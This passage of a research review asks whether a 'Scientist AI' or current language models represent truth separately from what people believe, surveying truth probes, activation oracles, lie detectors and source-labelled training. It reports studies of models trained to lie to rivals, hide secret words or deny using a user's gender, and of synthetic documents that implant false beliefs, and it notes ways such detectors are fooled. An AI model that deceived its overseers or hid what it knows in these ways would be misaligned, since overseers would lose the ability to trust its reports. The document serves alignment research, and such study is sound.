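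The post also argues that even if the Predictor has no goals, other people can add code that turns it into an agent, and no theorem about training can prevent that. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an earlier post, predicts that the design will have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI.

In the interview that Wiblin summarises, Bengio speaks of a "vanishingly small probability" that the AI would do something bad of its own accord. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as reliable in practice. One reader of his summary hopes that a slightly superhuman Scientist AI could tell developers that their alignment strategy had, say, an 88.5% chance of ending in disaster. Another replies that many developers wouldn't ask, or would go ahead anyway. Both assume that the number would be the AI's own estimate. A human simulator would give the number that well-informed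 people would give, and developers could get that by asking those people.

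## Do language models represent truth separately from what speakers believe?

A direct reporter and a human simulator can give the same answers throughout training, but they should differ internally. Outsiders can't yet examine a Scientist AI, but existing language models also learned mostly from what people wrote, and researchers have searched them for an internal signal of whether a statement is true, whoever is speaking. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour, so evidence from inside a network might help where correct feedback can't.

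The main tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a statement) and predicts whether the statement is true. Most probes are linear, so they measure how far the activations point in one direction. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0.

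A probe's high score shows that the model's activations separate the true statements in the test from the false ones. But a probe that tracked what a person who knew the answers would say could get the same score. So for each result, we need to ask whether a human simulator could have produced it.

### Early searches for a truth direction

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, appends "Yes" to a question and then "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true, so the method looks for a direction that gives them opposite and confident scores. If *p*⁺ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ its probability for the "No" version, the loss is

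(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises low confidence. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method did better across ten varied datasets than asking the model directly.

People's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. In the tampered vault, the predictor gives a 1% chance that the diamond is there, while a person who sees the footage gives 99.9%. A direction that tracked the predictor's probability would have a loss of 0.01², or 0.0001, while one that tracked the person's would have a loss of 0.001², which is a hundred times smaller because she is more confident.

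Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt included a character's opinion, contrast-consistent search could detect whether a statement agreed with the character instead of whether it was correct. They also proved that for any probe the method finds, an arbitrary probe can have the same loss. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes the general worry that a truth probe might track how many people hold a belief, or what somebody in the text would think.

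In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Even when it did, linear probes usually found the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. The probes couldn't have been reading a simulation of Bob, but they could have been reading a simulation of anybody else, since the models answered correctly whenever Bob was absent.

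In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four text datasets for detecting measurement tampering, which come closer to the SmartVault. A model reads a text and predicts several measurements that should reveal whether some outcome occurred. A detector then has to distinguish cases where the outcome did occur from cases where tampering made every measurement look right. The techniques they tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but fell short of the best possible performance. A simulated person who trusted the measurements would do no better than chance, so the design excludes the crudest human simulator, but not one that simulates a person who also reads the text carefully and notices signs of tampering.

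### Why a network would track truth at all

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) gives one reason why ordinary next-token training might produce a truth direction. False statements tend to occur together. In a set of annotated news articles, 2.09% of event mentions were definitely false. If these had been scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both have been false 0.044% of the time, but the actual rate was 0.09%. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the following text better by assigning a higher probability to another.

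They tested this in a very small network. Each training example stated an attribute of one subject and then an attribute of another, such as a country's capital followed by a politician's nationality. Both attributes were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both were random. In the limit of many possible attributes, keeping track of whether the first was correct saves

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

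bits when the model predicts the second. This comes to a full bit if half the examples are correct, and 0.08 bits if 99% are. The network first memorised each subject's usual attribute. Later it developed a direction that separated examples matching its memory from examples that didn't.

So there is a statistical reason for a language model to have something like a truth variable. However, "true" in this experiment means "most frequent in the training data". A similar network trained on the medical literature of 1980 would presumably have classified the stress theory of ulcers as true, and a simulator of majority opinion would have done the same.

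Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when truth and falsehood are equally frequent. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, though smaller ones showed no preference for it. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. (The shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter.)

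There was one exception to this pattern. When a different false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, the models still favored the correct answer, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. In larger models with up to 3 billion parameters, random errors again lost some probability. Once the models could learn which wrong answer went with which problem, the correct answer's share fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it.

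This matters because the errors people share often resemble a false rule more than random slips. Someone who believes the ground accelerates upward will apply that belief consistently. Krestnikov's models had no data from instruments or experiments that could contradict the false rule, whereas LawZero's data would include measurements. For subjects with few measurements, though, his result suggests that coherence alone won't favour the truth.

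### Letting a model label its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which fine-tunes a model on labels that the model itself has produced. It starts from a few examples with random labels, typically eight. It then picks further examples, gives each the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. The search looks for a set of labels with a high score on

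α × (predictability of each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Two different answers to the same mathematical problem can't both be right, for instance, so labelling both "true" counts as a contradiction.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this worked as well for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as training on correct labels. A system that imitated a typical person would repeat many of those misconceptions, but one that imitated an expert wouldn't, and the benchmark's correct answers came from people who knew the misconceptions were false.

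Wen and colleagues also chose a task that the model can do better than its human annotators. The task is to say which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time. Internal Coherence Maximization reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse. The method therefore can't have been simulating the annotators. But the correct labels are what the bloggers said about themselves, and many people describe themselves on the web. The model could have reached 80% by predicting what each blogger would say if asked.

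The method also works only if the right concept is already prominent to the model. Wen and colleagues tried it on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing, as expected, because nothing in the task description pointed to the sun. This means such methods find whichever concept is most prominent to the model, so they can find truth only if it is more prominent than opinion.

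Canavan and colleagues tested whether language models represent truth separately from what speakers believe. They took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods for reading truth from a model by over 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. A second test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about correctness, nearly every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. This included a probe trained on easy facts with known answers, in this case which of two numbers is larger.

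We would expect these failures if the methods had found somebody's opinion instead of the truth. Political leaning isn't quite the same as belief, and the model in these two tests was fairly small (8 billion parameters) and answered without reasoning first. But the developers of a Scientist AI could have the same problem and be less likely to notice it, because without correct labels they wouldn't see the accuracy fall.

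A third test is relevant to Bengio's hope that a system would at worst stay silent. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. Every method they tried was about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics.

### Falsehoods that somebody believes

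Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested probes on claims that a particular speaker would accept. They had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements that people of the time accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics that those people would have rejected. They set the probe's scale so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1.

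Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers made it play the character convincingly, but moved the period's false beliefs only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale. When someone challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it stood by those beliefs 14% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate claims the character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model doesn't seem to use the same variable for truth and the character's beliefs.

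More intensive training had a larger effect. A method that trains a written description of a character into the model moved the false beliefs by about 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. Fine-tuning a model on harmful material, which also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, moved statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. The variable that a probe reads can therefore shift during training, so a variable found in one model may not keep its meaning in the next.

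(A footnote in the paper allows that the probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief.)

This is good evidence that the model wasn't simulating Darwin's contemporaries, but it doesn't rule out a simulator of educated people today. They also reject the aether, so a variable for what they believe would give the same readings.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many probes don't even separate truth from the role a model is playing. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given as a helpful assistant and half in the role of a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes ranked the assistant's answers above the character's. That is easy, because each kind of answer came with its own instructions and a probe could simply read those.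 So they also placed both answers after the character's instructions, which removes the clue.

Two further tests were for other things a probe might be tracking. In one, the instructions describe a character who privately believes something false, like 7 × 6 = 13, but don't tell the model to state it. In the other, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

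| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Shared instructions | Private false belief | Formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
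| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The most striking result is from the formatting test, where four of these probes rated a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a correct answer in other brackets, so they were mostly tracking whether the answer followed instructions. The new probe in the last row avoids this because its training data includes questions where the instructions demand a false answer, so a compliant answer isn't always a true one. But there are probably other confusions that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on every test for a specific confusion, including the two above, yet scored 0.171 with shared instructions.

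von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly as a helpful assistant, because they wanted to recover knowledge that the models demonstrably had. That was sensible for their purpose. It also means that every answer in the dataset was one that a well-informed person could give, so a simulator of such a person could have produced the whole last row.

### One probe, two meanings

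In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) reproduced the central problem of ELK in a game small enough to analyse completely. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe for the bit using only conversations with allies.

In those conversations, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the training labels don't distinguish a probe that learns one from a probe that learns the other. Only the conversations with rivals do. For a Gemma model that had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive every rival, the probe's AUROC for the truth on the conversations with rivals was 0.006. Its scores were almost completely reversed, as they would be if it had learned the answer the game calls for.

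The model still represented the truth when it lied. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's training data did not determine whether it would learn to detect the truth.

The first probe didn't always fail. It scored 0.056 on one version of a Llama model and 0.815 on another version trained with different step and batch sizes. The second version had also learned to give rivals one fixed answer instead of the opposite bit, so the step and batch sizes may not explain the whole difference. The results fit the theory that the labels alone don't determine the outcome, which also depends on other details of training.

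The second probe needed correct labels from conversations where the truth and the expected answer differ. The vault's owner lacks these labels because they correspond to nights when the footage is misleading. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the successful probe may have been reading a stored copy of a word in the prompt, which is much easier than finding something the model has worked out. Jayabahu tried a version where the model had to infer the bit, but none of the models reliably deceived rivals in that version.

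Results also depend on which layer is probed. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes in early layers mainly detect whether a sentence contains a negation. A more stable truth direction appears in the middle layers, but less clearly for arithmetic and some harder factual tasks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a probe trained on what the experimenters know to be true may capture their labelling instead of the model's knowledge, especially where the model has no view of its own.

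### Asking one model about another

Some researchers replace the probe with a second language model, which takes the first model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. This second model is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined for the SmartVault. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. The examples were questions about the instructions the first model had received, about whether a text had a certain property, or about which words came just before or after a passage.

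They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to conceal information. In one set, each model gave hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed hidden instructions without disclosing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal method 52%. The oracle also beat the earlier internal methods on a third set of models, which acted on a user's gender while denying that they knew it. On one of the three tasks, though, a method that didn't use the model's internals did better than the oracle.

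This is some of the best evidence against a simple human simulator. The secret word was nowhere in the text, so neither a person who had read the text nor a faithful simulation of that person could have known it. But the secrets were easy to put into words, and the models used them all the time. A fact about transistors that the network tracks only to forecast camera footage would be harder to extract, because it would be harder to put into words and the network would use it less often.

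The oracle can also go wrong because it is a language model with plenty of knowledge of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods of this type on facts like a country's currency, and compared them with a model that saw only the original text and the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the better of the two methods and the text-only model both averaged 64%. For Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored higher, 68% to 61%. They also found that when the describing model had knowledge that the first model lacked, it often answered from that knowledge.

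Such a reporter would be neither a direct reporter nor strictly a human simulator, although an answer based on general reading may closely resemble what a person would say. The secret words in Karvonen and colleagues' tests avoid this problem, because general knowledge doesn't reveal which word a particular model is hiding, but the problem remains for ordinary questions about the world. The answers can also be too vague to help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check.

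### Telling belief from fact in conversation

LawZero's format requires a system to answer "is it true?" and "does she believe it?" separately. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested this by putting 13,000 questions to models of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models were 86% accurate on factual scenarios but much worse on false ones, particularly when the question was about someone's belief. In a typical error, a model failed to acknowledge that a user held a belief, because the belief was false.

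That is roughly the opposite of human simulation, since the model's view of the facts interferes with its report of what a person thinks. These models are now old. A newer study, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), extends the test from the verb "believe" to 18 expressions and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. As its title indicates, performance depends on the wording. If changing the verb is enough to change performance, models don't yet distinguish belief from fact as firmly as separate syntax would require.

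A perfect score wouldn't rule out a human simulator either. People can easily say "he thinks the Earth is flat, but it isn't", so a system that imitated them would pass.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden belief from many of a model's responses to the same case, then measures how well one stated probability substitutes for it. The stated probability gave over 90% of the full inference's predictive performance for the best models, but much less for weaker ones. This suggests that capable models have something like a stable estimate behind their answers and can state it when asked. But a human simulator's answers would also reflect a single estimate, the human's.

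### Why the experimenters already know the answers

Experimenters need to know what is true to score a probe or a report, so they prefer settled facts, such as capital cities, sums and the shape of the Earth. A simulation of a well-informed person also gets these facts right.

The better designs avoid part of this problem by separating the people who know the answer from the people who supervise the model. The bloggers knew their own gender, while the annotators had to guess. The people who trained the secret-keeping models knew the hidden word, and Roger and colleagues knew which measurements involved tampering. Each design rules out the explanation that the model is simulating the less informed people. In each, however, someone with the relevant information could have given the right answer, and the model may have learned a great deal about what such people say.

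To exclude the expert as well, a test would need facts that no speaker in the training data could have discovered. A small artificial world could supply them if its simulated speakers were all unable to detect certain events, and those events affected instrument readings that a model had to predict. Experimenters could train the model on the speakers' reports and the readings, with factual labels only for events that the speakers can verify. They could then ask the model about the undetected events, and also train a probe on the verifiable events and test it on the undetected ones. For those, the truth would differ from what a careful speaker would conclude. Jayabahu's difficulty with inferred bits suggests that such a test might take some effort to build.

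### Having a truth variable and reporting it

There is fairly strong evidence that language models have an internal variable that tracks whether statements about well-known facts are true. This variable can stay separate from the views of whoever the model is imitating, at least under light fine-tuning, and a carefully trained probe can find it even when the model is instructed to say something false. Most of the models tested had 70 billion parameters or fewer, so stronger systems may differ. None of the experiments shows whether the variable represents truth or what informed people accept, which is the distinction that matters in the tampered vault example.

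A model can have a variable that tracks truth and still not report its value. Jayabahu's Gemma model lied to every rival while its activations contained the correct bit, and the models in Karvonen and colleagues' tests denied knowing a user's gender while acting on it. The experimenters had trained the models in both cases to mislead. A Scientist AI would not be trained that way, but its factual queries would still have to connect to the variable that tracks truth.

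## Does marking a text as someone's claim keep a model from believing it?

Contextualization helps only if a model learns different things from "compound C is toxic" and "a chemist wrote that compound C is toxic". The second should make the model more confident that the compound is toxic only as much as the chemist deserves to be trusted.

LawZero doesn't appear to have published a test of this, but other researchers have trained language models on text with labelled sources. Their results suggest that a label can make a model believe a claim less, but that the effect is small and may vanish if the training data doesn't show how reliable the label is.

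### A label with a track record

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases made of random characters, so "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training examples were definitions, which linked an alias to a name. Others were questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did for a living.

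Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. In the first stage of training, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, without answers. It then did better on questions about the new aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag.

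This is encouraging for LawZero, because the model applied what it had learned about a source to claims that nothing else in its training confirmed. The tags meant nothing beforehand, so the difference must have come from their track records. The model also learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it could learn what a source had written without believing every source to the same degree.

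However, the difference was small, and the model partly believed the unreliable source too. In the first stage, a false definition left it slightly worse at answering new questions about an alias than no definition did.

In a more worrying variant of the experiment, the reliable tag was right about 95% of the time instead of always, and the unreliable tag was wrong about 95% of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions more than the unreliable source's few true ones, even though the answers in training contradicted the false ones and supported the true ones. In LawZero's data, a respected textbook would resemble the reliable source. If a model follows the textbook rather than the evidence on the few points where the textbook is wrong, it behaves like a simulator of experts.

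The model apparently learned more from one kind of record than from the other without keeping a link from each claim to its source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on its activations while it answered questions about an alias. When the tag had come first in the definition, the probes couldn't detect which tag it was. Without a link to the source, a model couldn't withdraw its belief if the source later turned out to be a fraud, whereas a Bayesian posterior would change. The probes did succeed when the alias came before the tag, so the layout of LawZero's records might matter a good deal.

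In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model absorbed "is" statements more than "is not" statements when tested directly on the person's name, but not when tested on facts about the person, such as which country they lived in. A small model may therefore associate someone with Marie Curie's biography about as strongly after reading that they are not Curie as after reading that they are.

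Larger models might do better, since the effect of the reliable tag first appeared at around a billion parameters and grew with size. But the effect weakened when each training step used more examples, and big training runs use many examples per step.

### Forty thousand documents that agree

Real sources come with names and institutions instead of random tags. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether names and institutions make a difference. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on one false claim at a time, using 24 in total, including the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

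LawZero would treat each of these documents as a communication act. Llama mostly learned the claims as facts. It used them in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates several steps removed from the claim. Its belief weakened only slightly when it was told that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

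Slocum and colleagues then changed who seemed to be speaking in the documents. One version used famous, credible people and institutions, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed every affiliation. None of these changes affected how far the model's answers agreed with the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Consistency and a clear statement of the claim mattered more.

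A Bayesian would also believe 40,000 varied documents that agree if she took them for independent reports, so believing them isn't foolish in itself. But she would give less weight to anonymous documents than to ones from trusted institutions.

Each false document also began with a short marker that ordinary text doesn't have. Together, the marker and the added web pages kept the model from mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still believed it. Someone who checked only whether the model volunteered the claim would wrongly conclude that the marker had kept the model from believing it.

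The model's existing knowledge protected it more than the sources did. Its belief in claims that contradicted basic science stayed brittle. For instance, after training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The probability the model gave a claim before training explained about 60% of the variation on most measures. This is a problem for claims that nobody in the data has verified, because a model has little existing knowledge with which to resist them.

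Slocum and colleagues didn't test documents that describe a claim as false, disputed or fictional, so their results don't show what an explicit warning would do. The Scientist AI would have to estimate whether each claim is true while it learns to predict the record. Neither this experiment, which used ordinary next-token training, nor the one with tags included that step. Together, the two experiments suggest that attributed wording isn't enough by itself to keep a model from believing a claim, so the Scientist AI would depend mostly on Requirement 4.6.

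### Labels from the start of training

A model might learn more about sources if it saw labels throughout its training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned faster when each training document began with its web domain. The paper suggests that a model may learn to prioritise useful sources. But labels that gave only a document's topic worked about as well, and a topic is a poor guide to reliability. The labels may simply help by grouping similar documents.

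Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring things from unlabeled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages in which labels revealed hidden features of how each text was generated. Given a short prompt without a label, models trained with labels were worse at inferring these features than models trained without them. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels caught up and did better on other tasks.

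A factual query to the Scientist AI is short and names no source, so it might have the same problem. LawZero could reply that source labels never show whether a claim is true, so the Predictor always has to practise inferring this. That reply seems reasonable, but only if training really makes the Predictor practise.

A model may not use a label even when the label is in its context. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. When Reuters was the reliable source, the unreliable one still influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% by GPT-4o and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may well do better.

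A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and then not use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates these two failures, and an experiment of its own on claims that nobody can check. In the experiment, fictional informants with known accuracy records offer either a natural or a spiritual explanation of the same event. The comparison measures how far trust earned on one kind of claim carries over to another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model only had to carry trust over to new claims of the same kind. LawZero needs it to carry over from chemistry to politics, so a version of the informant experiment that trains a model would be useful.

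### The tests LawZero proposes

In Remark 4.12 of the July paper, Bengio and colleagues list ways to test whether factual syntax means what it should. One is to read the Explainer's statements and check that answers about a claim are consistent with answers about who made it. The Explainer must always list the claim itself, so finding it there proves nothing unless the claim's truth also changes how likely the record is.

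The other tests compare answers to related queries. The table shows how well they would work on three kinds of system: one that believes whatever it reads, one that answers like an average person, and one that answers like a careful expert.

| Test | Believes what it reads | Average person | Careful expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same claim in factual and attributed syntax | Caught | Caught on popular myths | Passes |
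| Paraphrase and translation | Mostly passes | Caught where beliefs vary by language | Passes |
| Contradiction and entailment | Caught when sources disagree | Often caught | Passes |
| Subjects seen mostly as claims | Caught | Caught where popular opinion is wrong | Caught only where experts are wrong |

Asking a system the same question in different languages can show whether it is imitating an average speaker, because speakers of different languages can hold different beliefs. For example, many South Koreans have believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can kill. A system that imitated typical speakers of the language it was asked in would rate this danger higher in Korean than in English, while a system with a single estimate would give the same answer in both.

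Entailment tests work because people often break the rules of probability. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about an outspoken philosophy graduate named Linda. Most judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. A model that faithfully imitated these participants would make the same mistake, but one that imitated a careful expert would pass.

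The last row of the table is the most promising. Testers could withhold all the measurements on some subject during training, leave in what people wrote about it, and then compare the system's factual answers with the measurements. On most subjects the measurements would agree with the textbooks, so the expert simulator would pass again. To catch it, testers need a subject where the experts were wrong and the remaining training data contain enough evidence to show it.

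If LawZero starts with a fine-tuned language model, it also needs to score the model carefully, because comparing a true answer with a single false one can make a model look much more truthful than it is. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular error in 87% of pairs, but when he counted every possible random error, the correct solution received 59% of the probability.

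### A model that has read nothing since 1950

Experts have been wrong about many subjects. In 1950, most American geologists rejected the idea that continents move. Samples later taken from the Atlantic floor showed that the rock gets older from the ridge in the middle towards both coasts, as it would if the floor were spreading and pushing the continents apart.

Suppose developers train a Scientist AI on contextualized text from before 1950. They add later instrument readings as factual observations, giving the position, depth and age of each rock sample without commentary. Then they ask, in factual syntax, whether Europe and North America are moving apart. For comparison, they train two more versions, one without the readings and one with the ages shuffled among the samples.

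| What the answer reflects | No readings | Real readings | Shuffled readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own estimate | Low or unsure | High | Low or unsure |
| Geologists' opinion in 1950 | Low | Low | Low |
| Later text that slipped into the data | High | High | High |

The test should also include claims that experts rejected correctly, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's theory that Venus had recently been a comet, because a system that distrusted experts would also affirm that the continents move. With 50 rejected truths and 50 falsehoods that experts had rejected just as firmly, a simulator of those experts would have an AUROC of about 0.5, while a system that used the readings well would score higher.

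A low score could also mean that the system is too weak to interpret rock samples. To check this, testers could ask questions that no geologist has given an opinion on but that require equally difficult reasoning from the readings. If the system answers those correctly and fails only where experts disagreed with the evidence, it is probably deferring to the experts. The developers should also add whole archives of readings, because picking out the samples that matter would give the answer away.

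Unlike most of LawZero's tests, this one would catch a system that simulates any of the experts who wrote the training text. It wouldn't catch a system that works out what a careful person would conclude from the new readings. But no such person appears in the training data, so the system would have to extrapolate from geologists who had never seen the readings. That makes imitation harder than it would be for a system trained on today's textbooks.

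Researchers have already built models that could serve as a starting point. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents language models trained on old Polish text and also lists Ranke-4B, a set of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters, and compares it with others, including the 13-billion-parameter Talkie-1930. Talkie-1930 needs an average of 1.14 bits to encode each byte of text from before its cutoff and 1.61 for later text, so later writing is clearly less familiar to it. A few stray pages about continental drift in its training data might barely change these averages, so the shuffled readings are still needed.

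The experiment closest to the test itself used GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, filtered to remove later physics, and then trained it further on about 2,600 older physics texts. He then gave it, in the prompt, experimental observations that had historically led to quantum theory. But a model can accept evidence in a prompt without weighing it against what it learned in training. GPT-1900 also learned from ordinary text, which doesn't use separate syntax for facts and claims.

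No one appears to have run the full test, with contextualized records and instrument readings in the training data. It would require training a model from scratch, because any model fine-tuned from a modern one would already have learned that the continents move.
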